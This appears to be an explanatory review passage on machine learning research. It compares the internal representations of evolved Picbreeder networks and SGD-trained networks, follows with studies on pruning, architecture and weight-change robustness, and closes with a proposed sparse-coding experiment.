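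The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden units form irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetrical only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with one another.

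Changing single weights makes the difference visible in the output. Most changes to the evolved network leave an orderly skull, and some open its mouth or make it wink, while changes to the SGD network distort the picture incoherently. This is direct evidence that networks with the same output can respond very differently to damage. The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues chose different axes for the hidden activity, and they found similar results for two other images.

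However, this comparison isn't clean evidence against backpropagation. The evolved network developed its connections and weights together, and the people who bred it could change their goal as they went, whereas the SGD network had a fixed architecture and was trained to copy a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues explicitly avoid blaming SGD alone, and they expect evolutionary algorithms that pursue a single fixed target to produce fractured representations too.

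Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the architecture in a reply, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the sparse wiring of the evolved networks, replaced most of the weights with random ones and trained the networks by gradient descent. Some hidden units became symmetrical, but the networks never recovered the full organisation of the originals. The team also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that behaved like others in the same layer, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly.

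A vision-language model judged whether the picture still showed the same object after a single weight was changed. Each network's score is the share of its nonzero weights that passed this test. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, while networks with the same number of weights scored above zero when they were pruned by removing similar units. The number of layers also mattered, and the best depth depended on the picture. Which connections a network has can therefore matter more than how many. The score is imperfect because a weight that barely affects the picture passes without representing anything meaningful.

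*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) kept Picbreeder's evolutionary approach but replaced its human visitors with vision-language models. In the skull network it examined, changing weights usually left something like a skull, but no weights neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. Human choices may therefore be unnecessary for tolerance to weight changes, but neat control of individual features may need something more.

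None of these networks uses sparse coding, but the method would suit it well. An experimenter could train a one-pass network to reproduce an LCA classifier's output scores on a large set of images, then compare the two under noise, adversarial attack and the loss of units. The two networks would agree on individual images, not just on average, so differences in their errors on clean images could explain much less of the result.
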